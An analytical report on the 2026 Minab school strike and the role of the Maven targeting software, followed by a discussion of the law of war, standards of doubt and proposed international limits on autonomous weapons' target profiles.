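### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. Tomahawks fly to locations that people have selected, so the missiles did not choose the target autonomously. People approved the strike with the help of software, and several checks failed to show that the target was a school.

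The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and other outlets credit the same findings to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg versions should count as one account.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US target database still listed the school as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

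In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. That would date the pictures to around 2019, after the play markings had appeared in commercial images. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised.

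The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, the Palantir system that combines intelligence for commanders, had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this.

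The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and one might not have caught the error.

These layers show why counting checks can mislead. Suppose five reviewers each have an 80% chance of spotting a stale record. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all trust the same database, they may all miss it 20% of the time. Given five stale records, independent reviewers would almost certainly catch every one, while reviewers who shared their errors would miss one on average. The 2019 note was valuable because it came from somebody who had looked at the site instead of the record.

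#### Conflicting accounts

Six months earlier, Albergotti (2026) gave a different emphasis in a Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign.

| Source | Explanation | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor's sources, March 2026 | Analysts missed changes in the images and public evidence of a school | Not the cause, and might have caught the error |
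| Inquiry officials, in Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | Stale intelligence, haste and staff cuts | Some personnel relied on it too much |
| Palantir | The company isn't responsible for the underlying data | No evidence that its software was at fault |

Most of these accounts are compatible. Semafor's sources explain how the school got onto the target list, and the inquiry officials explain why it stayed there. Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed, but staff could still have relied on it for a check it didn't perform. After the strike, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. That suggests such a check was feasible, though not that Palantir had promised one.

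Albergotti also argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible for software that searches public records, but less so for image recognition. In Vals AI's later test, Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked this school as a target, even though the wall was visible.

Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven also differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says language models summarise documents and cannot yet make targeting decisions. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school as a target.

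#### The death toll and the inquiry

Every count exceeds 150, but the totals differ.

- Bloomberg's investigation gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.
- Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. It included 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child.
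- Military Times reported at least 168 in March, citing UN and Iranian officials.
- 72news, a Russian site summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, gave more than 170 in November.

The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March and has published no findings. The officials who spoke to reporters said it had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that senior officials meant to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. On 20 October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation was still going on (quoted in Rupar, 2026). The causes remained officially unexplained on 22 November, according to 72news.

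The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council's record.

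The claim that overreliance on AI contributed to the error is less certain. It comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report, and their account doesn't show that anyone would have caught the error without Maven. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

### Whether a person makes the system safer

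People can find evidence that the software lacks. A guard can call the village about a missing child, and an analyst can search for a school's website. Omnilert's staff dismissed nearly everything its software flagged in Baltimore County. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times are trying to automate more of the work, but all of them leave the final decision to strike to a human operator.

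Such checks take time. If a proper review of a target takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours. Central Command's former civilian-harm team of ten could do that in 50 hours each, but the one person left would need more than twelve 40-hour weeks. A commander who wants to get through all 1,000 targets sooner has to hire reviewers, shorten the reviews or skip some, and only hiring keeps the checks as good as they were.

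A human check can also increase total harm if it leads commanders to use a system much more often. If review halves the share of strikes that are wrongful, but the army then carries out five times as many strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises by a factor of 2.5.

Human reviewers can make mistakes that the machine didn't, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they reported that a climbing airliner was descending. However, removing the human would not have solved the Patriot crews' problem, because the software produced the wrong label.

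Human review therefore makes classification safer only if the reviewer has evidence that the machine didn't use, enough time to examine it, and a veto that stops the action. What the system does when time runs out also matters. If it fires unless someone objects, an overworked reviewer approves strikes by doing nothing, whereas requiring approval before firing means that overwork delays the response to a real attack.

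### The eight entities under two criteria

The depot's army now combines the rifle camera with the behaviour score from the loudspeaker test, without phone records.

| Entity | Rifle camera | Behaviour score | Both required | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Ignored | Ignored | Spared | Spared |
| Child | Ignored | Flagged | Spared | Struck |
| Farmer with a hoe | Flagged | Ignored | Spared | Struck |
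| Wheelchair user | Ignored | Flagged | Spared | Struck |
| Guard with a failed transponder | Flagged | Ignored | Spared | Struck |
| Intruder with a visible rifle | Flagged | Flagged | Struck | Struck |
| Intruder with a hidden bomb | Ignored | Ignored | Spared | Spared |
| Wounded attacker | Ignored | Flagged | Spared | Struck |

If the gun fires only when a target meets both criteria, it strikes only the armed intruder, so its precision is 100%. If it fires when a target meets either one, it strikes six entities and its precision is 17%. But if the wounded attacker leans on a branch that the camera misidentifies as a rifle, both criteria flag him because of his injury, and the precision of requiring both falls to 50%.

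Suppose the army uses the "either" rule to decide when to send a guard, rather than when to fire. The guard can take the child home, recognise his colleague and call a medic for the wounded man. But he won't be sent to the man with the bomb, who turned back when warned and triggered neither test.

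## Legal presumptions in doubt and proposed limits on target profiles

Even with two criteria and a human check, the depot's army will sometimes be unsure whether the person at the fence is an attacker. Under the law of war, an army that doubts whether somebody is a civilian must treat them as one. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption and whether a machine can apply it.

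### The treaty rules

The main rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified this treaty but accepts some of its rules as customary law, which binds all states.

| Article | Rule in plain words | Whom it concerns at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or their property | Everyone near the fence |
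| 50 | If in doubt whether a person is a civilian, treat them as one | The farmer, if his hoe looks like a rifle |
| 52 | If in doubt whether a house or school is in military use, presume that it is not | The village behind the fence |
| 41 | Do not attack a person whom you recognise, or should recognise, as hors de combat | The wounded attacker |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if it turns out to be wrong | The commander |

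Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for himself, but if he is taking them to the enemy, soldiers may attack him until he stops. A camera at the base would record the same images in either case.

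The presumption in Article 50 applies only to doubt about whether someone is a civilian, so it doesn't help the wounded attacker, who is clearly a soldier. Article 41 protects him, but it has no matching presumption for when it is unclear whether a soldier is surrendering or taking aim. Signs of surrender are also ambiguous. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. An engineer who programmed a gun to recognise white flags would have to choose between these meanings.

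The ICRC adds that an army using swarms of weapons that cannot recognise when people are surrendering or wounded could break the separate rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

### How much doubt protects a person

The protocol doesn't define "doubt". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares governments' interpretations of the term with the one in the ICRC's 1987 commentary.

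| Source | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Not while even slight doubt remains, in which case the attacker must seek more information |
| France, Spain | With reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | If the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Unless there is "substantial doubt" |
| United States | With an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than "mere speculation" |

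Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, a probability above 0.5. That threshold minimizes expected harm only if killing a civilian is no worse than sparing a fighter. It would allow an attack on a man who is 60% likely to be a fighter. The French and Spanish standards presumably would not, since 60% confidence is hard to call reasonable certainty. A British officer would have to decide whether the 40% chance that the man is a civilian counts as substantial. Critics of the ICRC commentary say its standard is unrealistic because armies rarely have complete intelligence.

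Courts have also avoided setting a numerical threshold for certainty. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "most thoroughly verified" information before the army could treat a civilian as taking part in hostilities. That standard would be hard to reconcile with the 20-second checks that one officer described for Lavender.

Sari sides with scholars who reject any fixed threshold and think the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the harm a mistake would do. The cost rule works the same way, and it shows a danger in this approach. Suppose a wrongful killing counts as nine units of harm and missing an ordinary intruder as one, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If the army fears that one intruder could blow up the whole depot, it might count missing him as 27 units. The threshold then falls to 9/36, or 0.25, and the gun may fire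 at someone who is three times as likely to be harmless as to be a bomber. Norway's standard would prevent that, however high the army's estimate. A legal presumption is therefore useful as a lower limit on the cost rule's threshold, because the people who estimate the harm from a miss are usually the people it would endanger.

#### Whether a threshold can express doubt

The ICRC argues that judgements about a person's status depend on context and cannot become numbers in a target profile. Sari replies that the presumption of civilian status prescribes only what to do when the evidence is too weak. A machine complies with it by holding fire whenever its confidence that a person is a lawful target is below a certain level. Lawyers can then ask whether a reasonable commander would have accepted that level.

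He is right that the rule governs what the attacker does, and a gun that holds fire protects the farmer whether or not it understands doubt. But the score has to measure doubt about the right thing, and the rifle camera's score for the returning guard doesn't measure whose side he is on. Holding fire at low scores also won't help if the system gives high scores to wrong identifications, as the US Air Force's target-recognition program did.

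Even an accurate score would often be too low. Where one person in 1,000 carries a gun, an alarm from the hypothetical gun-detecting camera is correct only 49% of the time, which does not meet even Norway's standard.

A threshold does not provide for the search for more information that the ICRC commentary also calls for. If a gun holds fire because a farmer scores only 0.6, someone still has to look at him through binoculars to check whether he is a civilian.

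### Why policing is stricter

In war, soldiers may attack an enemy soldier simply because he is one, even while he is asleep. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of firearms, however, police officers may shoot to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. They must judge the danger that a particular person poses at that moment, and his membership of a gang or an armed group is not enough to justify killing him.

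This difference affects which criteria can ever be enough to justify force. A tank's outline is good evidence that it belongs to an army, so in a war a match can provide much of the evidence that the target is lawful. But no outline shows that a person is about to kill somebody, so a correct match for "rifle" outside an American school gives police a reason to investigate but does not justify shooting.

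Policing rules can also apply during a war. If someone steals shells from a depot to sell as scrap, he is a criminal, and the guards should try to arrest him. If he steals them for the enemy, the rules for attacks apply. A guard can shout at him, block his way and find out more before deciding which rules apply. An automatic gun at the fence would apply one set of rules to everyone who matched its target profile.

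### When the checking has to happen

Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari divides the duty to verify into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses whether it is reliable, determines the target's legal status, and confirms that what is about to be hit is the target that passed the first three steps. Sari calls the last step individuation.

Attackers must make every feasible effort to verify that a target is military, but they aren't required to be right. The drafters considered an absolute duty to "ensure" that targets were military and rejected it as unrealistic. But the effort has to continue until the attack. Sari notes that under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, the army must keep checking that its intelligence is current even when a target is on an approved list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being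 a lawful target once the unit moves out. The school in Minab shows what can happen when a record stays on a list after the building's use has changed.

#### The ICRC's answer

If a weapon picks its own target, nobody can identify the specific target in advance. The ICRC concludes that humans must make every legal judgement before they activate the weapon, because they don't select the target afterwards. It treats the attack as beginning at activation and compares this to mines, for which legal duties begin when soldiers lay them. The commander must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active.

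The ICRC's standard is demanding, and it gets harder to meet the longer the gun is active. Suppose there is a 1% chance on any night that a civilian enters the depot's strip unexpectedly, and that the nights are independent. The chance of at least one such entry is 26% over a month and 97% over a year. A commander might reasonably activate the gun for one night but could hardly promise that no civilian would enter over a year. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on time and place. Even one night carries some risk, so its standard can't require complete certainty.

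#### Sari's reply

The ICRC lets machines do technical tasks but reserves legal judgement for humans. Sari objects that verification involves both, since a machine that matches a sensor reading to a stored profile is already gathering information and assessing how reliable it is. He also finds a tension in the ICRC's paper, where the ICRC insists that attackers keep collecting and analysing information during an attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets has to do this itself from then on.

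His most ambitious claim is that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. He argues that the position requires humans to individuate the target before activation, when it can be individuated only afterwards. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not, since it would still allow some autonomous weapons against objects.

The ICRC could answer that if a commander has established that everything able to trigger the weapon is a lawful target, nobody needs to know beforehand which target will trigger it. This might work for a defence system that reacts only to incoming missiles above an empty stretch of sea. It fails in a city, where the commander can't list everything that might trigger the weapon. The answer defends the ICRC's position only in the settings to which the ICRC already wants to confine these weapons, but that is enough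 to avoid Sari's dilemma.

#### Three designs

Proportionality makes the timing even harder. An attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage expected, and Sari argues that nobody can weigh the harm against the advantage when the target and place are unknown. He gives designers three options.

| Design | What the depot's gun would do | Main weakness |
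|---|---|---|
| Return control to a human | Show a guard the picture and wait for his decision | Takes time, and the guard may defer to the machine |
| Delegate the task | Weigh the harm to bystanders itself | Current systems cannot make such value judgements |
| Disengage | Stand down whenever a civilian or civilian property might be hit | Limits when the gun can fire, and relies on recognising civilians |

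In his August 2026 post for the Lieber Institute, Sari calls the first option "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the weapon down. In his longer paper he calls it only "suboptimal", which fits the depot better. An intruder who crawls 100 metres at 20 centimetres per second takes more than eight minutes, so a guard has time to look at him, whereas a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile.

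Delegation is the weakest of the three at present. Sari himself reports near-universal agreement that AI can't yet judge proportionality. Disengagement requires less of the software, but the gun would have to hold fire to spare a farmer's shed as well as the farmer, since damage to civilian property also requires a proportionality judgement. An intruder could exploit the rule by walking beside a villager. The rule also wouldn't protect a wheelchair user whom the software labels as a vehicle.

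Sari describes verification more accurately than the ICRC does, because a match made after launch is part of how the attacker learns what he is about to hit. But the ICRC better understands the danger, which is that a machine confirms only that a target fits the profile, so if the profile relies on proxies, the confirmation does too. Sari accepts part of this. He thinks the law requires human involvement, other things being equal, where humans can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. But he would allow a capable system to do all four steps if waiting for a human would destroy the military advantage, and the army that wants the advantage would make that judgement.

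### Limits on what a profile may contain

The proposals for new rules protect different people.

| Proposed limit | Whom it mainly protects | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No profiles that represent people | People on foot, including soldiers who surrender or are wounded | People inside or near targeted objects, or mistaken for them |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Drivers of ordinary trucks, people in houses and hotels | Crews of tanks and warships, bystanders |
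| Only places without civilians, for a short time | Civilians who stay outside | Soldiers inside who are hors de combat, anyone who enters unexpectedly |
| Existing law, with no new treaty | Whoever each army's own interpretation protects | People in cases where armies disagree about the law |

The ICRC wants the first three limits together, plus a ban on weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain. A human would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off, where its design allows this. Otherwise, the weapon would need to destroy or disable itself. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

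A ban on target profiles of people would distinguish between people and objects, as earlier weapons bans have. States have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind soldiers but not lasers that damage equipment. The ban would also share a problem with the mine ban, which is that a child can set off some anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC's wording covers weapons "designed or used" to target humans, so an army couldn't avoid the ban by relabelling a weapon and then aiming it at people. But the wording doesn't clearly cover a weapon that hits people only by mistake, so protecting those people depends on the other proposed limits.

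The second limit concerns objects whose legal status can easily change. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a hotel becomes one only in certain circumstances, such as when troops are staying there. A requisitioned civilian truck is one only while it carries soldiers. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Under its proposal, no autonomous weapon's target profile could include those trucks, even when soldiers were using them.

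Under the last option, governments would rely on rules they already have, including the protocol's duty to review whether each new weapon is lawful. This would let an army adapt its rules to a new weapon without waiting for a treaty. But because countries apply the different standards of doubt described above, a weapon that passes a Norwegian review might fail a French one, and the farmer's safety would depend on which country's depot he walked past.

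#### People inside the target

People can still die when target profiles are limited to military objects. A tank usually has a crew of three or four. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could kill all of them but couldn't select a soldier walking beside the tank as a target.

This makes some sense if the aim is to use machines only where their targets' legal status is stable. A tank remains a military object from one minute to the next, while a soldier can surrender in seconds. But a tank's crew can be wounded just as quickly, and they have no way to show it from inside. If a mine disables the tank and badly wounds the crew, the tank's shape and hot engine may still match the profile.

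A designer could reduce this risk by having the weapon attack only moving tanks, much as Harpy breaks off its attack when a radar stops transmitting. The weapon would then fail to attack parked tanks whose crews were ready to fight. Crews who climbed out would also be safer if the weapon could recognise people near the tank and turn away.

#### Whether a ban would cost civilian lives

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that good sensors could spare more civilians than soldiers do. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a version of this case, on the grounds that a machine doesn't have to fire first to save its own life and doesn't panic or seek revenge. If he is right, a ban on target profiles of people would outlaw weapons that might kill fewer civilians than the soldiers used instead.

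That is a serious objection, but its strength depends on how a machine compares with a soldier using the same sensor, since soldiers can use thermal cameras too. Making that comparison requires error rates for recognising surrender and wounds, which nobody appears to have published.

Much of the benefit would also remain under the ban, because a weapon could still use a human outline as a reason to stop, though not as a reason to fire. Engineers could still fit an anti-tank weapon with software that aborts an attack when people are nearby, or build a system that warns a human gunner that the man in his sights has dropped his rifle. The ban would only prevent machines from choosing people as targets, where their errors would be most dangerous. If tests showed that machines chose these targets far better than soldiers, governments would have a good reason to reconsider.

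The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon can't excuse an army from taking precautions. If the army could feasibly use another weapon that would let a human step in before the strike and save civilians, the law may require it to use that weapon instead.

### Where governments stand

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, which Lundgren and Wood were still quoting in November 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban target profiles of people. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles are exempt. An American depot could therefore install an automatic missile defence more easily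 than an automatic gun that fired at people. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive because it isn't a treaty.

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years writing elements for a possible agreement and, according to a United Nations transcript, adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The text isn't binding.

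The definition changed late in the process. In December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood quote the September text as adding "in a way that results in loss of life". They think the definition is still too broad, because debris from a missile defence can kill people on the ground.

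The three verbs could also leave a loophole. Sari reports that some delegations worry that if the definition covers only systems that perform all three functions alone, a government could have an operator click "approve" on whatever the machine proposes and then claim that the definition no longer applies. He would prefer "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification.

The final text of the UN talks affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts systems that can't comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what delegates removed from the text, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States.

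| Removed from the text | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | The text loses the conditions that Sari wanted to apply before armies delegated verification |
| International law beyond the law of war | Human rights rules for policing fall outside it |
| Design and development | It says less about choices made before a weapon reaches the army |
| Ethical considerations | Objections to machines killing people lose their place unless they are also legal ones |

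The first removal weakens the case for Sari's approach more than the case for the ICRC's. In August, he defended delegation partly by citing the draft's requirement that a weapon's critical functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That requirement would let an operator anticipate how the machine would verify a target and account for the verification afterwards. Without these words, armies could delegate under the draft with fewer safeguards than he described.

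The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews.

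Counts of support for new rules vary with who is counting and what they count. Human Rights Watch found in September that 76 states wanted to start negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or 55% of its membership. Khaama Press reports that around 100 states favour binding rules. The ICRC says 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument, though even that much support helps little where decisions require consensus.

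The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate without those two countries, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. This would probably produce stronger rules, but they wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out.

### The eight entities under the proposed limits

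Suppose the depot's army programs the presumption as a threshold and wrongly treats its rifle camera's scores as the probability that someone is a lawful target. It first uses Norway's standard, then takes "reasonable certainty" to mean 0.9. Next, it accepts a ban on profiles of people, so it has to remove body armour from its other gun's profile, but that gun may still fire at small ground robots. In the last column, the army also closes the strip to civilians and moves the village track away.

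| Entity | More likely than not | Reasonable certainty | Robots only | Robots only, strip closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Child | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Farmer with a hoe | Struck | Spared | Spared | Stays outside |
| Wheelchair user | Spared | Spared | Struck | Stays outside |
| Guard with a failed transponder | Struck | Struck | Spared | Spared |
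| Intruder with a visible rifle | Struck | Struck | Spared | Spared |
| Intruder with a hidden bomb | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Wounded attacker | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |

The stricter standard of doubt protects the farmer but not the guard, because the camera system identifies the guard's rifle with certainty. The ban on target profiles of people protects both men, but not the wheelchair user, because the software misclassifies her powered chair as a robot. She is safe only if the army also keeps civilians out of the strip.

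Under the last rule, the gun harms none of the eight, but it doesn't stop either intruder. The guards would have to answer the alarm and confront the intruders themselves, and could still lawfully shoot the man with the rifle.
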